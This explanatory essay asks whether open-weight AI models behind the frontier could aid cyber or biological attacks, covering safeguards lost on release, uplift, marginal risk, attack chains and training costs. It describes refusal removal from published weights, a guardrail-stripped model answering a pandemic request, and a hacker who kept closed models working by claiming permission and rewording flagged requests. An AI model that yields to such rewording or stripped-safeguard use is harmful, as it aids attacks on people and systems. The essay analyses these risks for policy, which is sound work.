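# Can "good enough" open AI models be used for cyber or biological attacks?

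## What is an open-weight model, and what would count as helping an attacker?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France publish such models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two in August 2025. A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Customers can use it only through the developer's service, so the developer can monitor their requests, refuse to answer or cut them off. The most capable models released at a given time, known as the frontier, have so far been mostly closed.

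Both kinds of model can write computer code and explain laboratory science, which is useful to people who break into networks or want to make a biological weapon. Much of the concern about open-weight models rests on the assumption that these people don't need the most capable models, only one that is good enough. Whether that is right depends partly on the models themselves and partly on what counts as help.

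### What the weights are

Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a lot of information but is a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions.

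Post-training turns the base model into a product. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The developer also teaches the model to decline dangerous requests at this stage. The results of pre-training and post-training are stored in the same file of numbers. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model or fine-tune it again, for example for a minority language or for writing up medical notes, without paying to repeat pre-training.

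People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative is the non-profit that defines open-source software, and its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to share the parameters, the training software, all legally shareable training data, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because Meta publishes the weights and the code to run them but withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can open or restrict the weights, code, data and licence separately.

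For misuse, the most important difference along that spectrum is whether the developer has published the weights. Most of the other differences hardly matter, because an attacker can do without the training data and, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, licence terms are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore.

### What a developer gives up on release

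Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. Some are built into the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside the model and work only if the developer controls the computer it runs on.

| Measure | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can examine requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
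| Filter requests and answers | Separate programs screen both | Filters work only where whoever runs the model keeps them on |
| Ban a user | The developer closes the account | There is no account |
| Repair a weakness | One update reaches everybody | The developer can issue a new version, but old copies still work |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | Hosting sites can delete their copies; downloads remain |

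Bengio and colleagues describe a case that shows why this control matters. Security researchers found experimental malicious software that contacted an AI company's service while it ran to get new code that antivirus programs would miss. The company could suspend the attacker's account, but Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline. The developer of an open-weight model may also run a guarded service, as the Chinese company Z.ai can for its model GLM-5.2, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, those protections don't apply when someone else runs the weights on their own hardware. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's built-in refusals.

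Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the options in the table as permanently lost. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy. Meta tried in March 2023 to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights spread to the public anyway. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared interest among countries.

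Open models should be compared with closed models as they exist, with imperfect safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, people who try to bypass those safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safe. A few protections also remain after a model's weights are published, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI considers refusals useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, even though an expert can remove them. Openness also offers privacy, freedom to adapt a model, and a base for research that no company can alter or retire. Still, developers have much less control over open models, and they can't reverse an open release, whereas they can choose to publish a closed model later.

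### Uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other tools available, such as web search. Suppose forty people who have never repaired a bicycle each have an afternoon to fix a broken gear. Twenty have a web browser, and twenty have a browser and a chatbot. If eleven of the first group and fourteen of the second succeed, the chatbot's uplift is three people in twenty. If the first group had no browser, perhaps four would succeed, and the uplift would appear to be ten in twenty. Most disputes about AI and weapons depend on this choice of comparison.

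Researchers do not use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the different meanings: researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any increase in human performance from access to AI; AISI means help for bad actors with harmful real-world tasks; and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people in the comparison. Only a study of people can measure the kind of uplift that matters for misuse. A benchmark scores a model's own answers against a fixed test, so it does not measure whether a person would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, and manage to follow a correct one.

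*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, includes an anecdote about Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon took an open-weight Chinese model whose guardrails someone had removed, told it he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make a particular virus, and the model answered. This is good evidence that nothing in the altered model blocked the request. It is not evidence of uplift, because the anecdote doesn't establish whether the answer was correct, whether a library would have supplied it, or whether a person without laboratory training could have acted on it. A refusal also doesn't show that a model is unable to help, so a test of an open-weight model that counts refusals as inability will underestimate the risk.

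Measuring this properly is harder than the bicycle example suggests. An experiment on real weapons work could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers set harmless stand-in tasks and hope the results carry over. It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that ordinary search engines now include AI and that participants may consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Both problems tend to make a real effect look smaller than it is.

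### Marginal risk

While uplift concerns a person and a task, marginal risk is the risk to society that a model's release adds to what existing tools, including other models, already allow. If a town has ten hardware shops that sell crowbars, an eleventh adds next to nothing to the risk of burglary, even though burglars use crowbars, but a shop that sells a key to every front door in the town adds a lot. Kapoor and colleagues give an AI example of low marginal risk, a model that repeats biological information already on Wikipedia.

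A model can rate high on one measure and low on the other. It may help a novice a great deal but add little marginal risk if an equally helpful model is already free to download. Even slight help may matter a good deal if many people can get the model.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for analysts: identify the threat and the attacker, establish the risk that exists without open models, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of marginal (added) risk, assess how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. They found six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete by this standard. Applying the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the models too, but considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. These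 judgments concern the models of early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for later ones, though the method has lasted.

Bengio and colleagues identify a weakness in measuring only the risk that the latest model adds: each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5 per cent, each looks tolerable compared with the one before, but together they raise the risk by about 63 per cent. An analyst's conclusion can therefore depend on whether the comparison is with last month's models or with a world that had none, and neither baseline is obviously correct.

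### Who the attacker is

What counts as help also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers to see whom they imagine misusing their models, and found little agreement. OpenAI's "novice" is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic training, while the Emirati company G42 describes someone with only introductory biology. Several policies don't describe an attacker at all. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such description, though they have the least control over who gets their models.

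A model that can explain things as many times as needed and find mistakes might keep an untrained person from giving up. Such a person usually lacks money and equipment, however, and may not know how to alter a model. They may not need to, since one skilled person can alter a model and post it for everyone else, as has happened with image generators.

A skilled individual needs less explanation and gains mainly time, or competence in a neighbouring field. Zhang summarises a five-step RAND scale that describes this sort of attacker as one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. An organised group, such as a criminal gang, can divide the labour and pay for hardware, so a model acts more like extra staff. With a private copy, the group also doesn't need to open accounts that a company might trace. A well-equipped state already employs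 experts and may have its own models, so its likely gains are speed and scale. States differ in their resources, though, and in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Whether AI mainly makes experts faster or makes novices capable is still disputed. In a remark from its safety policy, which Zhang reproduces, Google DeepMind says it expects people with low to medium resources to gain the most from help with biological and similar weapons, but thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal a closed model. They would not need to steal an open-weight model, because its weights are published.

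### Attacks as chains

An attacker has to complete every task in a sequence. The best-known description of this sequence for computer intrusions is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies a target, prepares a tool, delivers it, uses it to exploit a flaw, installs a foothold, keeps control of it from outside, and then does what they came to do, such as stealing data. Defenders can stop the attack by breaking the sequence at any stage, so help for the attacker matters most at the stages that are now slow or expensive. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for these bottlenecks in records of real breaches and in experts' estimates of what each stage costs.

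Biological attacks also take several steps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a study of an AI model for designing proteins, describes a chain of seven steps, from forming the intention, through planning and laboratory work, to release. Several of these steps involve physical materials and hands-on work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that information is only one part of the chain, and that no harm can occur until someone has made and released something physical.

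*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts this into arithmetic. If pᵢ is the chance of completing stage i, given success at all the earlier ones, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, times P, times the harm from one success. If any single stage is impossible, P is zero however good the attacker is at the rest. Now take an invented attack with two stages that need information, each with a chance of 1 in 2, and two that need physical work, each with a chance of 1 in 10. The attacker succeeds once in 400 attempts. A model that made both information stages certain would raise this only to once in 100, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* draws the reassuring conclusion that even very large help with information may not substantially raise the overall chance while the physical stages stay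 hard.

One in 100 is still a low chance, but it is four times the old chance, so the expected harm is four times as great. That matters when a single success could kill a great many people. A little help with every step can also do more than a lot of help with one. If all four chances in the example rose by half, the attacker would succeed about once in 80 attempts, even though no step had become certain. *The Case for ESM3* makes a version of this argument, citing earlier mathematical work by Sandberg and Nelson, against the view that a biological AI model is dangerous only if it transforms the whole chain by itself.

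Real attacks also offer more than one way to complete some stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats two of its biological stages as choices between routes, so blocking one route stops only an attacker who cannot find another. Computer intruders have many more alternatives than people doing laboratory work, and they often lose little more than time when an attempt fails.

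## Why might a model behind the frontier still be dangerous?

According to the "good enough" argument, open-weight models can be dangerous even if they never catch up with the best closed ones. It has four premises:

1. An attack needs a fixed level of ability, and it makes no difference whether a better model exists somewhere else.
2. An attacker can tolerate faults that a company selling a product has to fix, such as errors, poor safety training and uneven quality, so a small group can leave those problems unsolved.
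3. Following costs less than leading.
4. Nobody can recall released weights.

If all four premises hold, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will later be available to anyone who wants it, and will stay available. Some of the premises are better supported than others. It is nearly certain that nobody can recall released weights, but whether an attacker can tolerate a model's faults depends heavily on the attack.

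### How well the premises hold

Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has to watch the frontier, where costs keep rising. But whether a model could help a novice hack the American power grid depends on a fixed level of ability, which quickly becomes cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it.

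Image generators behind the frontier can already cause harm. A fake sexual picture of a real person is harmful once it is convincing, and a sharper picture from a better model adds little to the harm. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many prominent image models could run on a phone or a laptop, and that once somebody had fine-tuned one to make such pictures, non-experts found it much easier to use than photo-editing software.

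This argument applies less well to hacking because the ability an attacker needs can change. Defenders fix flaws and improve their monitoring, so breaking into a well-run company may take more ability in two years than it does now. But many organisations are slow to make these improvements. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that everyday hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and describes a young man of modest skill in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware, though this is a judgement rather than a test result. For badly defended targets like these, the ability an attacker needs may hardly be rising.

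An attacker can tolerate some faults that would make a model a poor product. A company with millions of customers needs a model that refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, and that handles whatever people ask of it. Missing safety training helps an attacker, and weakness at tax law doesn't matter to someone looking for flaws in software. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a newsletter article that mostly defends open models, describes them as good at keeping pace on key benchmarks but much less good at working reliably across varied situations. A model like that may still be adequate for one narrow misuse. Wrong answers do hurt an attacker, but how much depends on whether the attacker notices them and can try again.

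Matching an existing AI capability costs less than reaching it first, because hardware and methods improve and because a follower can train on a leader's outputs. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Until then, someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to afford to run it. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. By a rough estimate in Interconnects, running a model of that size would take on the order of a hundred specialised chips and cost something like $10,000 a day. One day would use up the whole budget of the lone skilled attacker on the RAND scale. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise conclude that the largest open models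 mainly help well-resourced attackers. Some of them work at Z.ai, which publishes such models, but their point about hardware is sound. Hardware costs delay individuals from gaining an ability more than they delay criminal gangs, which can afford to pay.

Nobody can recall released weights, so the stock of usable models only grows. An old model can also become more dangerous after its release. Toner raises the possibility that someone will find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

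### "We Have No Moat"

An early version of the argument was about business. In April 2023 a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, circulated an internal memo saying that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an investors' word for an advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it.

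Sernau was writing a month after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had spread to the public. Hobbyists had since run it on laptops and fine-tuned it for around $100 a time. They used a method called LoRA, which expresses the changes to a model in a form up to several thousand times smaller than the full set. These changes can be combined, so one person could teach the model to follow instructions and another could add tool use without anyone repeating the original training. Sernau expected these outsiders to overtake the big laboratories.

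Sernau's memo also said that outsiders had "obviated" the problem of responsible release rather than solved it, since whole websites already offered image models with no restrictions. He called the companies' control over the use of their models a fiction, because anyone with an unsanctioned purpose could pick a free model instead.

The business forecast has mostly failed. Closed models still lead, by several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Sernau thought giant models were slowing Google down, but the developers of the leading open models later built them too. By 2026 the largest open models had about a trillion parameters, compared with 13 billion in the models he admired. The outsiders who kept up were mainly companies able to train from scratch, which he had called the hard path in his memo. Some of his evidence was weak even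 then. One claim of parity with Google's chatbot relied on GPT-4 as the judge, a method he himself called suspect. His remark about unsanctioned users has held up better because it didn't depend on open models outcompeting closed ones.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made misuse a central concern of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They discussed dangers including targeted scam emails and attacks on critical infrastructure, and suggested giving outside researchers controlled access to the most capable models instead of publishing the weights.

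Sceptics reply that similar alarms have repeatedly passed without the feared harm. Interconnects recalls the fears about GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI withheld in 2019, and about GPT-4 in 2023. These cases show that people have repeatedly set the dangerous level of capability too low. They are weaker evidence that no such level exists, because the good-enough argument predicts no harm from models below it. Even Interconnects treats the danger to computer systems as more tangible than the earlier worries.

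### The lag as a countdown

Suppose that closed models reach the ability an attack needs at time t, and that open models trail them by a lag L. Open models then reach that ability at

t + L

however far the frontier has moved by then. If closed models pass the mark in January 2027 and the lag is eight months, open models pass it in September 2027. The closed models of September may be far better than those of January, but that doesn't change the date. A growing gap in ability between the two kinds of model protects nobody unless it also lengthens the lag in time.

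This is a simplification. There is no single L, because open models may keep up in ordinary coding but fall behind in hacking or biology. An attacker may also need months to acquire the hardware and software needed to turn a model's weights into a working system.

The lag between frontier and open models gives defenders what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. If defenders start preparing when a frontier model gains a dangerous ability, they are exposed only if their preparations take longer than the lag. With a lag of eight months and preparations that take fourteen, they are exposed for six months. Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities before they arrive and making modest efforts to delay their spread. Toner's suggested preparations include better security for critical infrastructure,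 stockpiles of protective equipment, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and many of them don't involve AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers a reason for hope: AI will make a given kind of attack twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and governments tend to react strongly to the first small disaster. Such an early warning is plausible for hacking, which happens every day, but bioterrorism is so rare that, as the essay concedes, there may be no attempt between those two points. A ban after a first small disaster would also leave existing copies of the models in circulation.

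### Can the leaders protect everyone else?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a more reassuring view of the same process. In their model, a developer's spending on computing, i, determines performance, p, in two steps:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ is the amount of computing that the money buys, and fₐ is the performance that a developer gets from that computing. As both improve over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a set accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

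They illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X" and three developers whose budgets stay constant. At first, none of them can train a model with it. Then the largest investor can, later a medium-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the largest investor's models are well past Capability X. Dangerous abilities therefore spread, but the leaders reach them first and keep an advantage, which they can use for defence. For example, their models could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

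This is consistent with the threshold model. Pilz and colleagues describe the leader's advantage over the follower, while t + L is the time when the follower reaches a fixed level. The follower can reach that level even when the leader is still far ahead. Publishing weights also gives individuals access sooner, because they can use a model as soon as a richer developer releases it instead of waiting until they can afford to train one.

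The disagreement is about whether a defender's better model cancels out an attacker's weaker one. With software it partly can, because fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it, whatever model they have. But a better model doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed the fix. Defensive AI may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act on them, which the networks' owners can be reluctant to give.

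Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where attackers may have a built-in advantage. They suggest that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a point where further improvements make no practical difference, though leaders could still run many more copies than anyone else. Toner accepts that frontier models can help with defence in some cases, but sees this as one part of using the buffer well, not as a substitute for it.

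### Two toy calculations

The figures in both examples are invented.

*Toy example 1: retries.* A model has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 90 per cent for 22 runs. A better model that succeeded half the time would pass 90 per cent in four runs. An attacker who can make 18 more runs can therefore reach about 90 per cent without the better model.

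The result depends on the runs being independent. "One in ten" could instead mean that the model always beats one target in ten and never beats the others. In that case, 22 runs against a single chosen company would have only a 10 per cent chance of success, but one run against each of 22 companies would still have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A weak model is therefore more useful to a criminal who will accept any victim than to a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry.

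Attackers also have to be able to fail and try again. If each failed run carries a 5 per cent chance that the target notices and locks the attacker out for good, the chance of success over 22 runs falls to about 67 per cent. Attackers avoid this risk when they search for flaws in software they have copied to their own machines, because the target cannot see the failed runs.

As a second toy example, suppose an attack is a chain of five stages. Without a model, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the first four stages and a 10% chance at the fifth. A model raises the chance at each of the first four to nearly 100% but leaves the fifth at 10%.

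| | Stages 1 to 4 | Stage 5 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% each | 10% | 0.6% |
| With the model | 99% each | 10% | 9.6% |
| With the model, and up to 22 tries at stage 5 | 99% each | 90% | 87% |

As in the earlier four-stage example, help with some of the stages raises the odds a good deal, but the unaided stage caps them. Here the odds rise about fifteenfold, and the cap is 10 per cent. The attacker can exceed it only by improving the odds at the fifth stage, and in the bottom row does so just by retrying, without a better model.

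Hackers can often retry after a failed attempt. An attempt may take minutes and cost little, and the attacker can usually tell whether it worked, because it either gives access or doesn't. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful if the attacker can easily check which answer is right.

Biological work rarely offers such a check. An attempt can take weeks or months and uses up materials. At two months each, 22 attempts would take more than three and a half years. Mistakes can also stay hidden, because a model's wrong answer may look like a right one until someone has done the work. If all five stages in the chain instead had even odds of success, someone who noticed each failure at once and repeated only that stage would need ten stage-attempts on average to finish. Someone who learned of a failure only at the end would have to run the whole chain 32 times on average,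 or 160 stage-attempts.

An error-prone model is therefore much less useful for biological attacks than for hacking, even before counting the laboratory skill that an untrained person lacks. But a trained team might find the laboratory work easy, and a well-guarded computer network may give an intruder only one chance. One successful biological attack could also do far more damage than one computer intrusion, so the biological risk could be serious even if success is unlikely.

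### Testing the argument for marginal risk

An attacker with a capable model may pose no more danger than before. Kapoor and colleagues give six steps for checking whether a model adds risk. In 2024 they rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low, and their reasons show what anyone arguing that "good enough" models are dangerous has to establish at each step.

1. Threat and attacker: a model good enough for robbing small firms may not be good enough for disabling a power grid, so "dangerous ability" is too vague.
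2. Existing risk: an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to cover them all. A model that merely matches the free tools attackers already had adds little.
3. Existing defences: organisations protect themselves in layers, so that one flaw doesn't open everything, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Evidence of added risk: Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models.
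5. New defences: defenders have better access to their own systems than an intruder has, so they can get more out of the same models.
6. Assumptions: the low rating took for granted that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and that the balance between the two sides would not change dramatically as models improved.

The answer at step 4 also depends on how well closed models resist misuse. Security staff routinely look for flaws, so a company that monitors requests can't easily tell them from attackers. The hacker in Uren's account told the models that he had permission. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. If closed models stop so little misuse, an equally capable open model adds less risk by comparison, but only because the closed models'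 safeguards are weak.

The assumptions at step 6 resemble Pilz and colleagues' hope that leaders will use their advantage for defence. So the framework shows where the good-enough argument needs evidence, but doesn't refute it. Evidence is needed most on whether defenders use the time the lag gives them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

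### When small increases add up

The earlier example of ten releases, each adding 5 per cent, is an objection to the marginal-risk test itself. Developers also have not settled which baseline the test should use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that their safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the technology of, say, 2023 or with the most dangerous models already available.

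Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recounts that OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 after deciding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. By then, anyone using OpenAI's test could count gpt-oss among the existing models.

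Makers of closed models reason similarly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their safety policies that they consider competitors' models when judging the risk of their own. The reasoning is that one company's stricter safeguards protect hardly anybody if a rival already offers the same dangerous ability with weaker safeguards.

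Williams and colleagues reply that this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Those conditions often fail. An attacker may choose a famous model over a more capable but lesser-known one, and switching from a closed model to an open one can take hardware and skill. They add that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

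*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open release only against earlier open releases.

Defenders of the marginal approach can fairly reply that withholding one model does not withdraw the others, so a single developer's decision can change only the added risk. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible guide for one decision, but using it doesn't limit the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then judging each addition against it.

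Someone would then have to estimate the total risk, which is harder than estimating a difference because catastrophes are rare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this for several kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware against small businesses. It estimates the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI and when all the attackers in the scenario use it fully. This keeps the baseline fixed, but many of the inputs are still estimates.

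The threshold model makes it even harder to work out how much risk each release adds, because harm depends on reaching a certain level of capability. Nine models below that level might add almost no risk and the tenth nearly all of it, after which the eleventh would seem to add little. A developer that expects others to publish therefore has a reason to wait and release second. Pilz and colleagues think that most such thresholds are gradual, with risk rising steeply but not all at once. That would give some warning, but it would also let every developer that released a model during the rise argue that its own release was not the one that mattered.

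## Can a small group build a near-frontier model?

The third premise of the good-enough argument is that catching up with the leading models costs less than developing them first. That is probably true, but small groups may still be unable to afford it. In January 2026 Arcee AI, an American start-up with about thirty staff, released a large language model that it had trained from scratch for around $20 million. The model was good but still some way behind the best open ones, whose makers have raised billions. Small groups have come closer to the frontier by starting from weights that a richer company had already published.

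### Who makes open models

The most capable open models come from large or well-funded companies, among them Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 but was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, nearly ten times its value when it joined the Hong Kong stock exchange that January. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $300 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, over twice its revenue, and raised about HK$31.4 billion (some $4 billion) by selling shares in July, according to Li (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Its sales have since grown fast. Its online platform's August revenue was equivalent to $1.6 billion a year, according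 to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

Moonshot is also well funded for a start-up. *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (Lv, 2026) cites people familiar with the company's July 2026 funding round, who said it raised more than $3.5 billion and valued Moonshot at $35 billion. That month Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, and Mistral's Large 4, released in October, has 1 trillion.

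The Chinese companies may have help that doesn't show in their funding rounds. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee describes developers that bear heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees want to limit American use of Chinese models, which may bias their account, but the losses are not in doubt. Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan in those six months.

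Small laboratories that train from scratch are much rarer. Arcee is the clearest case because it has published its costs. It trained the base of its Trinity model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days (about 1.6 million chip-hours), and The Decoder reports that the $20 million cost used roughly half of the venture capital it had raised. *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* (Bort, 2026) reports that the company compared the result with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which dated from April and July 2025. If Arcee's own comparison is fair, a team of thirty had reached the level of a much larger company six to nine months earlier. Arcee later released a version of Trinity trained to reason at length and work as an agent.

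Other small labs have made different compromises. Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle, trains from scratch and publishes its data and code along with the weights, but its largest Olmo 3 model, released in late 2025, had only 32 billion parameters. Nous Research built the largest version of Hermes 4, also from 2025, on Meta's Llama 3.1. Prime Intellect, an American company that has raised $130 million in a round that included Intel Capital, built INTELLECT-3, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base model.

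The third group, volunteers who adapt released weights, is the hardest to count. Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's latest large model, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which store each weight with fewer digits to take up less memory. These counts leave out versions that people kept to themselves. In the model's first months, the people who shared their work had mostly tried to make it easier to run rather than train it further. That makes sense given its size, since GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and the models that Sernau's hobbyists fine-tuned had at most 13 billion.

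### Published methods and falling costs

A group trying to catch up can read how the leading open developers trained their models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained an earlier model on 27 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with code and reasoning material near the start. Z.ai then increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 200,000, and followed this with several rounds of post-training. Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3. It also released three pieces of the software it had used for training, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Prime Intellect went further and also released its datasets, practice tasks and tests, according to *INTELLECT-3*.

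These publications save a follower from repeating failed experiments, which can be expensive and which outsiders rarely see. They don't supply chips or, usually, the data. Z.ai, for instance, has not disclosed the data it used specifically for GLM-5.3.

Part of the fall in training costs comes from the design of the models. A common rule of thumb for the computing that pre-training needs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

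where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens it trains on. Older models used all their parameters every time. Most large open models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their parts. Trinity has 400 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, so by this rule it needs around a thirtieth of the computing that an old-style model of the same size would need. The saving is real, though a mixture of experts is usually somewhat weaker than an old-style model with the same total.

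Headline training costs can mislead. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, but said this covered only the final training run, not the research before it. Arcee's $20 million is easier to interpret because it came out of a small company's budget, but Arcee already had relevant experience. According to Data Phoenix, it started out post-training other developers' models for corporate customers, and began training its own partly because some customers were uneasy about Chinese models.

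Whether training is getting cheaper depends on the level of ability a developer is trying to match. Arcee roughly matched Llama 4 Maverick nine months after Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, released it. But the largest open models grew from about a trillion parameters in April 2026 to nearly three trillion by the end of July. These examples fit Toner's distinction between reaching a fixed level of ability and keeping up with the frontier. The good-enough argument requires only that a fixed level become cheaper to reach.

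### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed of the cheaper methods. A developer gives a strong "teacher" model questions or tasks, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. The student learns to imitate answers that would have taken people a long time to write.

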